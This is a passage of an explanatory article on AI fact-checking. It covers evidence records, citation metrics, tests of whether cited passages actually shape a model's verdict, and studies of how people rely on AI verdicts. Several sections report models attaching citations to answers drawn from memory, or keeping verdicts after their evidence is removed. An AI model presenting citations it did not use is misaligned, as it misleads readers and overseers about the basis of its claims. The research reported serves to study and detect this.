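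### Tracing the quotation

The book is *Carbon Shift*, a 2009 collection of essays that Homer-Dixon co-edited. Penguin Random House's page for the book lists a chapter by J. David Hughes called "The Energy Issue: A More Urgent Problem than Climate Change?". In *No . . . I did not say wind energy is 'Idiot Power'*, Homer-Dixon says that Hughes wrote the passage, reprints it in full, and puts brackets around everything the picture left out.

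The picture joins a fragment about the steel, coal and iron ore that go into a two-megawatt windmill to the famous sentence about never repaying the energy. It leaves out the 48 words between them, in which Hughes asks how long a windmill takes to repay its energy. He answers that it could take three years or less at a good site, but "in a poor location, energy payback may be never". He then begins the famous sentence with "That is", so it restates what can happen at a poor site.

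The picture is therefore wrong about the author and misleading about his point. The sentence could still be true, and Hughes evidently thought it was. Homer-Dixon complains that it is trivial when taken alone, because putting a wind turbine in such a place would be pointless.

### Evidence that arrives with a verdict

The system in the experiment received none of this directly. Its first text came from Putterman's article and opened with her headline, which begins with "No". The second opened with "Factually Inaccurate". Both texts already contained an answer to the question the model was supposed to work on.

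PolitiFact and the system answered different questions. PolitiFact rated as "False" the picture's claim that Homer-Dixon had written the words, whereas the system had to judge a statement about energy. Putterman adds that it would be inaccurate to think no windmill ever generates as much energy as was used to build it, so the system had some basis for its answer. But that was her conclusion, and the only figure supporting it was Hughes's estimate.

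At least four of the eight claims in the experiment came with a passage that already stated a conclusion. For a claim about a satanic-themed hotel in Texas, one text included the sentence "The claim is fabricated". A person reading such a text may think they are weighing evidence when they are reading someone else's verdict, and without the author's name they can't find out whose it is. These passages can also make accuracy tests less reliable, because when the claims and correct answers come from fact-checking sites, a system can score well by finding the fact-check and repeating it.

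The record can include fact-checks. Putterman's list of sources links to Homer-Dixon's post, and her judgement may be useful to know. But a model should follow those links and quote what it finds there, then list the fact-check separately, with its rating and the exact question the fact-checker was answering.

### Authors, dates and gaps

Two other claims from the experiment show why each passage needs an author and a date. One was that all tea bags contain harmful microplastics. Both texts came from companies that sell tea in plastic-free bags, Organic India and The Tea Spot. The companies happen to name themselves in the text. If the model had cut those sentences, readers wouldn't have known that the authors had something to sell. (How far to trust an interested source is a harder matter, and people may disagree about it even when they know who the author is.)

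The other claim was that Cristiano Ronaldo was the only European captain who didn't wear a rainbow armband at Euro 2020. The first passage was about the 2022 World Cup. The second was about the right tournament, and according to it many other captains had worn ordinary armbands, yet the system predicted "True". Listing the events and their dates next to the passages would have made the mismatch easy to spot.

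The model should also record what it looked for and couldn't find, as in "We searched the council's archive and found no 2021 timetable". Otherwise, a reader can't tell whether anyone looked. A Polish fact-checker told Warren and colleagues that "the lack of information is also information", because it may show that a popular belief has no good data behind it. When fact-checkers can't find what they need, they ask officials or academics, and they will know what to ask if the model has stated exactly what is missing.

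### The energy figures

To find out whether windmills produce as much energy as they use, researchers add up all the energy a wind farm uses, from making the parts to dismantling them. They divide this total by the energy the farm produces in a year to get the energy payback time. A farm that used 6 units in total and produced 9 units a year would have a payback time of two thirds of a year, or eight months.

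Das and Nandi report the same figure, eight months, for a real 114-megawatt farm in Jordan. *Developing onshore wind farms in Aotearoa New Zealand* gives 0.4 to 0.5 years for a 176-megawatt farm, using real construction data. The farm was still under construction, so its output must have been a forecast.

Some wind turbines take longer to recover the energy they consume. Das and Nandi put the energy payback time of a 102-megawatt offshore farm at 2.68 years. They also describe a 400-megawatt farm in Texas that produces 3.4 times more energy than it consumes over 20 years, which implies a payback time of about six years. A 600-watt turbine in Tainan, Taiwan, would need 160.9 years under local wind conditions, so if it lasted 20 years, it would recover only about an eighth of the energy it consumes.

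These figures include maintenance and dismantling, while the claim is only about the energy invested in building a windmill. This makes no difference for the large farms, because a farm that generates enough energy to cover the larger total also covers the smaller one. It could matter for the Taiwanese turbine, but the generator alone accounts for 62.5% of the energy, and the turbine would take about 100 years to generate that much.

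If that result is right, the sentence in the picture is literally true of at least one windmill. But a careful record also has to show that the turbine is less than 1/3,000 as powerful as the two-megawatt machine Hughes was writing about, and that Das and Nandi are summarising somebody else's study.

### The finished record

A short record for the windmill claim could look like this. A full record would add links, longer passages, and the date and tool used for each search.

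| Part | Content | Source, date and type |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | A windmill could spin until it breaks and "never generate as much energy as was invested in building it" | Picture credited to Homer-Dixon, online since 2015 |
| Questions | Who wrote this? What was the context? Can a windmill fail to repay its energy? Do wind farms usually repay it? | |
| Searches | The quotation; the contents of *Carbon Shift*; "wind farm" with "energy payback time" | |
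| Passage A | "selectively excerpted from a chapter written by David Hughes" | Homer-Dixon, 2018; statement by the book's co-editor, who has an interest in the matter |
| Passage B | Hughes's name and chapter title in the list of contents | Penguin Random House; publisher's record |
| Passage C | Payback in "three years or less" at a good site; "in a poor location, energy payback may be never" | Hughes, 2009, as copied by Homer-Dixon |
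| Passage D | "an energy payback time of 0.4–0.5 years" | *Developing onshore wind farms in Aotearoa New Zealand*; primary study |
| Passage E | "The total energy payback time of this WPP is eight months" (WPP means wind power plant) | Das and Nandi, 2025; secondary source |
| Passage F | "an EPBT of 160.9 years" (EPBT means energy payback time) | Das and Nandi, 2025; secondary source |
| Existing verdict | "False", on whether Homer-Dixon wrote the words | Putterman, 2019; fact-check |
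| Gaps | The page number in the book; the original studies from Jordan and Taiwan; any figure for a large turbine at a poor site | |

The justification then needs only four sentences, each with its passages:

| Sentence | Passages |
|---|---|
| Homer-Dixon attributes the words to David Hughes, who has a chapter in the book. | A, B |
| The passage allows for payback within three years at a good site and for no payback at a poor one. | C |
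| Studies of large wind farms in New Zealand and Jordan put the payback time at less than a year. | D, E |
| A review reports a payback time of about 161 years for one turbine in Taiwan. | F |

The person who gives the verdict still has to choose which question to answer. "False" is a reasonable answer to the picture as most people would understand it, because Homer-Dixon didn't write the words and the large farms here produce many times the energy put into them. "True" is also reasonable if the picture is read literally. Warren and colleagues counted "False" as correct in their experiment, but a participant who had seen this record might have had grounds to object.

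### How well do models copy out passages?

*Can LLMs Extract Human-like Fine-grained Evidence for Evidence-based Fact-checking?* (Jarolím, Fajčík and Makaiová, 2025) tests what sounds like the easiest of the eight jobs, copying out a passage. It uses 186 pairs of claims and documents in Czech and Slovak. The claims came from readers' comments under online news articles, and annotators had already found a relevant document for each one. Two people from a pool of eight paid non-experts then separately highlighted the smallest part of the document that supported the claim.

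Sixteen open models got the same task. The people could highlight text, but the models had to copy out each passage word for word. The share of unusable answers ranged from 4.3% to 61.8% across the models, often because the passage didn't appear in the document. This count doesn't distinguish an invented sentence from one with a single altered word.

The researchers also measured how far the words in two selections overlapped, on a scale from 0 to 100. They compared each model with both sets of human selections, one made in a program called Label Studio and the other in the team's own tool. These are the results for some of the models, with their size in billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model):

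| Who made the selection | Unusable answers | Overlap with the Label Studio set | Overlap with the other set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (72) | 4.3% | 43 | 27 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (685) | 7.0% | 38 | 34 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32) | 28.5% | 55 | 33 |
| gpt-oss (120) | 32.8% | 42 | 35 |
| Qwen3 (14) | 40.3% | 56 | 35 |
| The other human annotator | none | 48 | 48 |

Jarolím and colleagues point out that two of the models, with scores of 55 and 56, agreed with a human annotator more than the humans agreed with each other. This is true only of the Label Studio set, and no model scored above 39 against the other set. The scores also exclude claims for which a model gave no usable answer. Qwen3's 56 therefore rests on at most about 111 claims, which the researchers warn may be the easier ones.

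The human score of 48 means that two people who read the same document for the same claim often highlighted different words, so there may be no single correct passage for a model to find. The test was also fairly easy, since the models didn't have to search for the document or look for evidence against the claim. Finding relevant material is a separate difficulty. Warren and colleagues cite an earlier evaluation in which professional journalists judged just 58% of an automated tool's evidence sentences to be relevant.

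Newer and larger models may well copy text more reliably, but developers don't have to depend on that. A program can number the sentences in a document, ask the model for the numbers of those that serve as evidence, and copy the sentences itself. Jarolím and colleagues suggest a related fix, restricting what the model can write so that its answer has to be valid.

The prompt that Jarolím and colleagues used raises a different problem, because they instructed models to avoid whole sentences where possible and "choose the shortest meaningful spans that stand on their own". Given Hughes's passage and the windmill claim, a model that followed these instructions perfectly would return the fragment in the picture. An evidence record should keep the sentences on either side of a quotation, even if that gives the reader more to read.

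### Citation precision and recall

Once a model has written its justification, someone has to check whether the citations support it. Two common measures are *citation recall*, the share of sentences that the cited passages fully support, and *citation precision*, the share of citations that support at least part of their sentence.

The windmill justification has four sentences and six citations, all of them sound, so it scores 100% on both measures. Suppose a model added a fifth sentence with the invented claim that the Taiwanese turbine stood in a forest, and cited Passage F for it. Suppose it also added Passage D, which is about New Zealand, to the citations for the sentence about Taiwan.

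- Citation recall: 4 of the 5 sentences have full support, which is 80%.
- Citation precision: 6 of the 8 citations support their sentence, which is 75%.

The forest sentence lowers both scores, because it lacks support and its citation is useless. The extra citation lowers only precision, because Passage F still supports the sentence about Taiwan. A model that cited every passage after every sentence would keep its recall high but give the reader many useless links, so it makes sense to report both scores.

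Recall here doesn't measure how much of the relevant evidence the model found. The windmill justification would still score 100% on both measures if it left out the Taiwanese turbine, or if it were a single sentence reporting that PolitiFact had rated the picture "False". The scores also depend on which person or other model judges what counts as support.

### What an automatic quotation check can establish

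Checking a quotation is simpler, because a program only has to search the source for the quoted words. A match shows that those words appear, in that order, in that copy of the document. This search catches invented passages with almost no effort, and it would have caught many of the bad answers in the Czech and Slovak test.

The check would also flag some harmless slips by professionals. Snopes quotes Hughes's passage as stating that windmills "might never generate as much energy", but the word "might" isn't in the passage. The summary box in Putterman's article quotes the picture's phrase about energy "invested in building it" without the "in". A developer could relax the check to let such slips through, but a check that ignores one small missing word might also ignore a missing "not".

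The picture, on the other hand, would pass a program that searched for each of its fragments, because both match Hughes's text word for word. The program can't detect that 48 words are missing from the middle, that those words change the meaning, or that the name underneath is somebody else's. It also can't check whether Hughes was right about windmills.

The program also has to search the right document. In the experiment by Warren and colleagues, one of the system's explanations for its "False" verdict described the words "poorly placed windmills may never generate enough energy payback" as "the original quote". Those words appear in the text that the model received, so a search of that text would find them. But they are Putterman's summary of Hughes, and a search of Hughes's own passage would not find them.

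## Does the cited evidence determine what the model says?

Suppose a model cites a timetable for its claim that the library was open 48 hours a week in 2020. Anyone who opens the link can check whether the timetable gives that figure, but not whether the model got it there. The model may have picked up the number from an old news article in its training data and attached the citation afterwards.

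The hidden failure matters most when a model also gives a verdict, because a reader who sees "refuted" above two timetable lines will naturally assume that the model based the label on those lines.

### Citations that don't support the sentence

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, asked 14 models to research questions on the web and write reports with links. A program fetched each cited page, and another model judged whether it supported the sentence citing it. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% led to a relevant page. But the share of citations that supported their sentences ranged from 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5. More searching lowered this share, with GPT-5.4's falling from 79% when it could use its tools twice to 17% when it could use them 150 times.

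These figures may exaggerate the problem. When a link came at the end of a passage, the program applied it to every preceding sentence without one, including any that the link was not intended to support. Automatic judges of whether a source supports a claim also make many mistakes. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) tested eight of them on a deliberately hard set, and the best had an F1 score of 0.75. (F1 combines how often a judge is right when it finds support with how much of the real support it finds, and a perfect score is 1.) *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites an evaluation with much better results, from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search.

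Sometimes a model has read the right evidence but quotes too little of it. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), models had to back up clinical claims with exact quotations. Claude Opus 5 substantiated only 37.1% of its claims this way. The figure rose to 85.1% when another model looked for the missing support in the sections Opus had read. Most of the claims were supported, but a reader with only the quotations couldn't have confirmed many of them.

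### Citations that played no part

In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, which actor plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. It answered Heath Ledger and cited an article about him. They then copied four words of its answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", onto the end of a plot summary of a Batman television episode, and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary.

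Across three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, the citation moved to the doctored passage for 9% to 15% of sentences. Other researchers had trained three versions of the model further by rewarding correct answers, and these versions did no better overall.

The experiment shows that the model sometimes chooses citations by matching words, but not where the name "Heath Ledger" came from. To trace the source of an answer, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, took a number, usually a date, that appeared in both a model's answer and the passages it had read, replaced it with a false one throughout the passages, and asked the question again. A model that gives the false number has used the passages, while one that repeats the original has used its parametric knowledge.

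Six small open models drew between 1.2% and 15.7% of their classifiable answers from parametric knowledge, meaning what they had learned in training, rather than from the passage they were given. For Qwen2.5-7B, the rate rose from 4.6% when researchers changed the dates in the passages by two to five years to 16.3% when they changed them by 120 to 200 years, so the model was more likely to ignore a passage that looked badly wrong. In the four larger models, at least 89% of the answers from parametric knowledge still included a citation.

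A standard automatic support checker did no better than chance at picking out these answers. The researchers had edited the passages to disagree with the model's memory, and the checker missed the contradictions. Abbas and colleagues instead attribute the result to the model choosing a passage that agrees with the answer it remembers. That can't explain this experiment, but it is plausible in ordinary use, where the source and the model's memory usually match and even a perfect checker would approve the citation.

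### Removing the evidence and asking again

Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, devised a test specifically for fact-checking, called Fact-Ablated Evaluation ("ablated" means removed):

1. The model receives a claim and a numbered list of sentences. It returns a label (supported, refuted or not enough information) and the numbers of the sentences that justify it.
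2. A program deletes those sentences.
3. The model judges the same claim again from the sentences that remain, and cites some of them.
4. The program repeats the deletion and the question until it has removed cited sentences four times.

The correct label for every claim is "supported" or "refuted". If the cited sentences were the only evidence, the model should change its answer to "not enough information" once they are removed. One claim, for example, is that Queen is a British rock band formed in London. After the sentence establishing this was removed, the model still answered "supported" and cited an unrelated sentence.

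The scoring takes some getting used to. Every answer is compared with the original label, so abstaining counts as an error and a model that depends on its evidence should see its accuracy collapse. The main measure is:

immediate sensitivity = 1 − a₁/a₀

Here a₀ is the accuracy with all the evidence and a₁ is the accuracy after the first removal. A sensitivity of 100% means that accuracy fell to zero after the removal, and 0% means that the removal did not change it.

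On FEVER, Llama-3.1-8B labelled 83.08% of claims correctly. Its sensitivity was 43.79%, so after the first removal of the sentences it had cited, it still labelled about 46.7% correctly (83.08% × (1 − 0.4379)).

Deng and colleagues also report how much accuracy a model has lost by the fourth removal, which lets us calculate the last column below.

| Model, tested on FEVER | Accuracy with all evidence | Immediate sensitivity | Accuracy after first removal | Accuracy after fourth removal |
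|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.1% | 43.8% | 46.7% | 26.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 87.2% | 54.9% | 39.3% | 19.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 81.9% | 60.0% | 32.8% | 13.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 83.2% | 67.0% | 27.5% | 3.8% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 80.8% | 75.2% | 20.1% | 1.3% |

Deng and colleagues conclude that off-the-shelf models rely more on parametric knowledge than on the evidence. The figures don't support such a strong conclusion. Four of these five models lost more than half of their accuracy at the first removal, and the answers that stayed correct may not have come from memory. FEVER's annotators recorded enough evidence to settle each claim, but not necessarily all of it. The models also didn't cite all the recorded evidence. Llama's first citations covered only 69% of it, so the rest was still available on its second attempt.

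The accuracy of Gemini and the larger Qwen model had fallen almost to zero by the fourth removal, which suggests that they had been using evidence left after the earlier removals. This explanation fits Llama and GPT-4o-mini less well, since they still gave the original label for 27% and 19% of claims.

### What training changes

Developers often fine-tune a model for fact-checking by training it further on claims, evidence and correct labels. When Deng and colleagues did this with Llama, its accuracy on FEVER rose to 96.18%, but its immediate sensitivity fell to 10.75%. After four removals it was still right about 86% of the time. Someone choosing by accuracy alone would have preferred this model to every one in the table.

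It may not have been recalling facts, though. Deng and colleagues left out claims whose correct label was "not enough information", so this training never rewarded the model for abstaining. It could have learned to choose between the other two labels whatever it was shown. It was still right far more often than chance, but the wording of the claims could have helped. *Evidence Grounding vs. Memorization* (Upadhyay, Erickson and McGuinness, 2026) cites earlier research showing that models can do well on FEVER without reading the evidence, because of biases in how its claims are written. In the paper's own test on 300 claims from a different dataset, GPT-4o-mini got 71.67% right from the claim alone and 84.33% with evidence and instructions to reason step by step.

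As a remedy, Deng and colleagues train the model on each claim twice. It learns to return the correct label and the evidence when all the sentences are present, and to return "not enough information" and cite nothing when the evidence is removed. Before training, three other models look for evidence the annotators might have missed, and the researchers count as evidence any sentence that at least two of them select.

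Llama trained in this way had an accuracy of 95.66% and an immediate sensitivity of 99.06%. Its sensitivity was also at least 92% on three datasets that it hadn't trained on. But on one of these, which covers claims about climate change, its accuracy was 74.9%, compared with 84.5% after ordinary fine-tuning, perhaps because it abstained too often.

### Tests on newer models

Deng and colleagues tested only small or old models. The closest tests on 2026 models use other tasks, and their results are mixed.

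*Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) describes AI agents that answer questions by analysing scientific data. The researchers removed the data that determined each answer. Claude Opus 5.5 still got credit for the original answer 85% of the time, but it had no option to abstain. When the researchers added an option stating that the data were insufficient, the model chose it 59% of the time, and credit for the original answer fell to 37%. Developers can therefore reduce the problem a lot just by offering this option, though it didn't eliminate the problem here.

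Models seem to abstain more easily when they have little to remember about a question. In *EarthRecord* (2026), which asks about changes to land in satellite images, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol each abstained in 35 of 36 runs where the evidence was insufficient. GPT-6 Astra abstained in all 36, but it also wrongly abstained in 39% of runs on questions that asked it to recognise what the images showed. In *EviScope* (2026), Gemini 3.5 Flash correctly abstained every time researchers removed the evidence.

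Researchers can also supply false evidence and see whether a model follows it. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, gave models simple factual questions, each with a sentence that stated a wrong answer. GPT-5.5 followed the sentence 98.4% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 99.1%. When the models had already given their own answer, the rates fell to about 84% and 85%. So a supplied sentence can almost completely determine what a recent model says, at least when the sentence states the answer outright. This may worry fact-checkers, because a model that follows its sources this closely will also repeat their mistakes.

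Evidence in a fact-check usually needs more interpretation. In *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026) first asked seven somewhat older models to judge claims several times without evidence. They then gave each model accurate evidence for the claims it had consistently got wrong. This corrected only 25% to 44% of those verdicts, depending on the model. In the remaining cases, a reader would have seen the right evidence listed beside a wrong answer.

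### Comparing models' reasons with experts' reasons

*Beyond Verdicts* (Ghafoor, Manzoor and Hou, 2026) examines the explanations that models write. It uses 84 false health claims, each of which misrepresents a real study it cites. Reviewers from Health Feedback, a fact-checking site, had already explained what was wrong with each. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Qwen3-32B judged the same claims.

The researchers broke each explanation into reasoning paths. A path goes from the study's methods and findings, to the reason they don't support the claim, to the name of the fallacy, such as hasty generalisation. A model's path matched the expert's if the fallacy was the same and the other parts had roughly the same meaning.

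A path that didn't match the expert's could still be good. For a claim about hydroxychloroquine, the expert identified a hasty generalisation. A model found that too, but added that the claim left out relevant evidence. The researchers therefore checked whether each unmatched path was grounded in the study, relevant to the claim and sufficient for the verdict.

| | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Qwen3-32B |
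|---|---|---|---|
| Judged "incorrect" from the claim alone | 84.9% | 76.6% | 82.1% |
| Judged "incorrect" with the full study | 74.6% | 44.6% | 73.4% |
| Claims where the reasoning matched the expert's | 32.1% | 8.3% | 15.5% |
| Reasoning paths that matched or passed the checks | 81.7% | 86.9% | 80.3% |

Models rarely gave the expert's reasons, but when they reached the right verdict, their reasons were usually acceptable. The last row, however, depends heavily on the judgement of one researcher, who rechecked the paths that had failed the grounding check. The recheck raised Qwen's share of grounded paths from 49.6% to 81.1%.

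The first two rows are stranger, because all three models rejected more of these false claims when they hadn't seen the study. That doesn't show they judge better without it, since a program that called everything "incorrect" would score 100%, and the models may have seen Health Feedback's reviews in training. But the study did affect the verdicts, often for the worse. Claude accepted 12.7% of the false claims as correct from the claim alone and 38.6% with the full study and detailed instructions. A misrepresented study probably contains results that seem to support the claim, so a model that accepts them uncritically can make the same mistake as the person who cited it.

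An acceptable explanation may still not be faithful. A model could have learned in training that a claim about hydroxychloroquine is false, then search the study for a flaw and find a real one. Ghafoor and colleagues would rightly accept that path, even though the model had reached its verdict before finding the flaw.

### Which passage made the difference?

Fact-Ablated Evaluation removes all the cited sentences at once, so it doesn't show which of them mattered. Attribution methods estimate the effect of each passage separately. *Explaining the Role of Evidence in Data-Driven Fact-Checking* (Bussotti, Baraldi and colleagues, 2026) tests two of them, LIME and SHAP, which run the model on the same claim many times with different subsets of the evidence.

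Suppose a model assigns "refuted" a probability of 30% when it has only the councillor's claim, 40% when it also has either one of the two library timetables, and 90% when it has both. The 2020 timetable adds 10 points if it comes first and 50 if it comes second, so its SHAP value is the average, 30 points. The same is true of the current timetable. The remaining 30 points are the baseline without either timetable, which could come from parametric knowledge, the wording of the claim or a general preference for that label.

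These methods can reveal habits that a list of citations would not. On one dataset, RoBERTa, an older language model that the researchers had fine-tuned for fact-checking, seemed to use evidence mainly to refute claims and to answer "supported" by default when it found nothing against them. On AVeriTeC, the baseline outweighed the evidence for every label. Llama-3.1-70B seemed to make more use of the evidence, but Bussotti and colleagues were limited to 100 runs per claim, compared with 500 for RoBERTa, and they treat its results as a rough guide.

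Running Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 Mini hundreds of times per claim was impractical, so the researchers asked the models to list the useful passages instead. Claude was good at separating useful passages from irrelevant ones, but its list doesn't show that those passages affected its verdict.

Attribution methods also cannot yet show whether the model used a particular citation. If two passages contain the same fact, removing one may not change the answer, even if the model had used it. Abbas and colleagues compared ten methods of detecting answers that came from what the model learned in training rather than from the passages, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Removing one passage at a time scored between 0.54 and 0.67. The best methods, which compared how likely the model was to produce the disputed number with and without the passages, averaged 0.79.

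Even those mostly detected which answers the model could produce from memory, rather than which ones it did. Qwen2.5-7B could have produced 220 of its answers from memory, but it followed the edited passages in 191 of those cases. When the researchers used their detector to flag suspect citations, more than half the flags were wrong. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) argues that inputs and outputs alone can't show whether a model used a source, so it investigates which internal components influence the model's citations.

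### Is it enough that the passages suffice?

A reader who can see that the timetables settle the library claim may not care how the model reached its view. Mathematicians can check a proof without knowing how someone thought of it, and a reader can likewise check that a drop from 48 hours to 36 is a quarter without knowing what happened inside the model.

This is a good reply when the passages are complete and the reader can judge them, especially if the model gives no verdict of its own.

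But readers often can't tell whether the passages are enough. Ghafoor and colleagues note that it can take an expert to tell a sound argument about a medical study from an insufficient one. Readers also can't see what the model left out. A model that settles on an answer first may look only for passages that support it, even if it never states that answer.

The reply also doesn't help people who accept a verdict without checking it. They depend on the system's track record, which may be misleading if the system did well on old claims because it had memorized the answers. It could not have memorized the answer to a claim about last week's council meeting. Sources can also change. If the council corrected its 2020 timetable from 48 hours to 45, the fall would be a fifth, but a model that relied on memorized information might still report a quarter.

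Some readers may treat the model's verdict as a second opinion that confirms the documents. If the model's knowledge came from training on a newspaper article that is also in the evidence record, these readers would be counting one source twice.

Finally, when no passages are sufficient to support a verdict, the reader needs the model to abstain. Pavlíček and colleagues report that in the 2025 AVeriTeC contest, no system scored above 0.1 on claims with conflicting evidence or too little of it. A verdict given without enough evidence may still be right, since the model may have learned the answer in training, but the reader can't confirm it from the record. A newsroom that wants to use a model's verdicts can at least test whether they depend on the cited passages, by deleting those passages from a sample of its past cases and counting how many verdicts stay the same.

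## Do people judge claims better when they can see the evidence?

Even if a model's verdict depends on the passages it cites, readers may never look at them. An ideal experiment on whether evidence helps would randomly assign people to four groups and give them all the same claims. One group would see only the claims, while the other three would also see the evidence, the model's verdict, or both. Everyone would decide whether each claim was true, and the researchers would count mistakes separately for claims the model had judged correctly and incorrectly. Most existing experiments leave out at least one of these groups, so it matters which groups each one compared.

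### Evidence one click away

The experiment by Warren and colleagues that included the windmill claim had 208 participants, all native English speakers recruited online. For each of eight claims, they saw an AI system's verdict, its certainty score and two boxes they could click to read the texts the verdict was based on. One group also read an explanation of the verdict. Another read an explanation of what made the system more or less certain, and a third got only a sentence restating the verdict and the score. The system was wrong on half of the claims.

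Most people used the boxes. 64% opened both texts for every claim, and only three people never opened any. After each decision, participants ticked everything they had based it on:

| Basis for the decision | Share of decisions |
|---|---|
| Evidence | 67.8% |
| AI explanation | 51.8% |
| AI verdict | 41.1% |
| AI certainty score | 31.0% |
| Own knowledge | 20.3% |

They accepted the system's advice 73.4% of the time when it was right and 35.7% of the time when it was wrong. So they could often tell good advice from bad, but they still accepted more than a third of the bad advice.

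These figures don't measure how well people judged the claims. Participants chose between "use AI prediction" and "do more research", so someone who always chose more research would have avoided accepting any wrong verdicts without ever reaching a right one. Warren and colleagues had planned to ask whether each claim was true or false, but they changed the question after a few trial sessions because people were reading the evidence and paying little attention to the AI. They also added a five-minute limit for each claim.

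Every group saw an AI verdict and could open the evidence, so the experiment can't show how much the evidence helped, or whether people would have done better without the verdict. Some of the evidence texts also contained a verdict.

Real explanations made people less likely to open every text. In the two groups that got one, 55% and 57% did so, compared with 83% in the group that didn't. But all three groups accepted wrong advice at similar rates, between 32% and 39%, and the differences could be due to chance.

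Participants gave the certainty score too much weight. They accepted 62.6% of the high-certainty verdicts and 46.5% of the others, even though the researchers had balanced the claims so that high-certainty verdicts were no more likely to be right.

They also wanted to know who had written the evidence. The instructions told them to assume all of it was reasonably reliable, but some "found it difficult to fully trust" texts without a named source. With the names hidden, they tried to guess the source from the format, the language and especially the use of statistics, which are worse clues than a name. One participant usually sided with the AI if the evidence had figures "from respectable sources", although nothing on the screen showed whether the sources were respectable.

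### Why so few people click on links

In most other experiments, people did not check the sources. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 American adults hard trivia questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. An imaginary assistant called Theta answered each question, and half of its answers were wrong. Some answers came with an explanation, some with three links, some with both and some with neither.

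When participants had links, they clicked on one only 25.8% of the time. Warren and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the rate was about 7%, even for questions about health.

The 25.8% and the 64% are not directly comparable, because one is a share of cases and the other is a share of people. Comparing people in both studies is fairer and still shows a very large gap. 61% of Kim and colleagues' participants never clicked on a link, whereas about 1% of Warren and colleagues' participants never opened a text.

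Convenience probably explains part of the difference. Warren and colleagues' texts were short and opened beside the claim, while a link led to a whole web page where the relevant line might take time to find. The tasks also differed. Warren and colleagues asked people to imagine that their job was to release assessments of claims, which gives them more reason to check than answering a trivia question does.

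People may also be more likely to click on sources when they are being watched. Before their main experiment, Kim and colleagues had 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT while describing their thoughts aloud to a researcher. They clicked on sources at a rate of 63.8%, even though the sources were ordinary links. Someone reading the news at home is more like the participants in the online experiment, because no researcher is listening.

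When Theta was wrong, people who clicked a link reached the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't click. Careful people may be more likely to click, so opening the links may not explain the whole difference. People who clicked still ended up with Theta's wrong answer nearly two thirds of the time, even though the linked pages were mostly accurate.

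### Passages compared with explanations

The nearest thing to the ideal experiment is from 2023. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 people to judge 20 claims each as true or false. The claims were difficult, because their authors had written them to fool readers. The researchers divided the participants into five groups of 16:

- The first saw only the claims.
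- The second also saw ten paragraphs from Wikipedia, without any verdict.
- The third saw a short explanation by ChatGPT, which included its verdict.
- The fourth saw both the paragraphs and the explanation.
- The fifth saw two explanations by ChatGPT, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false.

People who saw only the claims judged 59% of them correctly. Those who also saw the paragraphs got 73% right, and those who saw the explanation got 74%, so the two helped about equally on average. People took about one minute per claim with the explanation, compared with two and a half with the paragraphs.

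The results differ greatly depending on whether ChatGPT's explanation gave the right verdict, which it did for 78% of the claims.

| What people saw | Accuracy where ChatGPT was right | Accuracy where ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation with verdict | 87% | 35% |
| Paragraphs and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Two opposing explanations | 73% | 56% |

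When ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanation did worse at judging claims than people who had nothing to read. Many of those who read it wrote that it looked convincing, especially when it quoted the retrieved paragraphs, even if the quotation or the reasoning was wrong.

The people who had only the paragraphs avoided most of this harm, but their accuracy on those claims was still only 54%, which is close to guessing. These claims may have been harder, and for 18.5% of all the claims in the test, the ten paragraphs didn't contain all the necessary evidence. Participants with the paragraphs were also more confident than those with only an explanation, including when they were wrong.

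Adding the paragraphs to the explanation raised accuracy from 35% to 43% where ChatGPT was wrong, but with groups this small that could be chance. Accuracy with the paragraphs alone was 54%, 11 points higher than with both. That difference is the most direct evidence here for withholding the verdict, but again the groups were small.

A newer experiment on a related task supports the same conclusion. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had people check details that an AI system had supposedly extracted from articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place. About 30% of the details were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three paragraphs that best matched the AI's answer, and a third had an explanation from a model prompted to justify the answer, though some explanations disputed the answer instead.

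The paragraphs and the explanations both saved time. People with the paragraphs judged the answers about as accurately as those with the full article, but people with the explanations accepted more answers and missed more errors. Irons and colleagues suggest that the full article may still be best for complicated answers, such as the main finding of a study.

*CANDY* (2025) provides evidence on the other side. People judged Chinese claims alone, with the search engine Baidu, or with GPT-4o. At every level of education, they were more accurate with GPT-4o than with Baidu, and most accurate when GPT-4o could also retrieve information from the web. But the people with Baidu had to find the evidence themselves, so the result is a poor guide to a system that finds the passages for them.

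### What happens as models improve

The average result of Si and colleagues' experiment depends on how often the model is right. If *p* is that share, and people's accuracy in each situation stays the same, then the expected accuracy is:

- with paragraphs: 79% × *p* + 54% × (1 − *p*)
- with an explanation and verdict: 87% × *p* + 35% × (1 − *p*)

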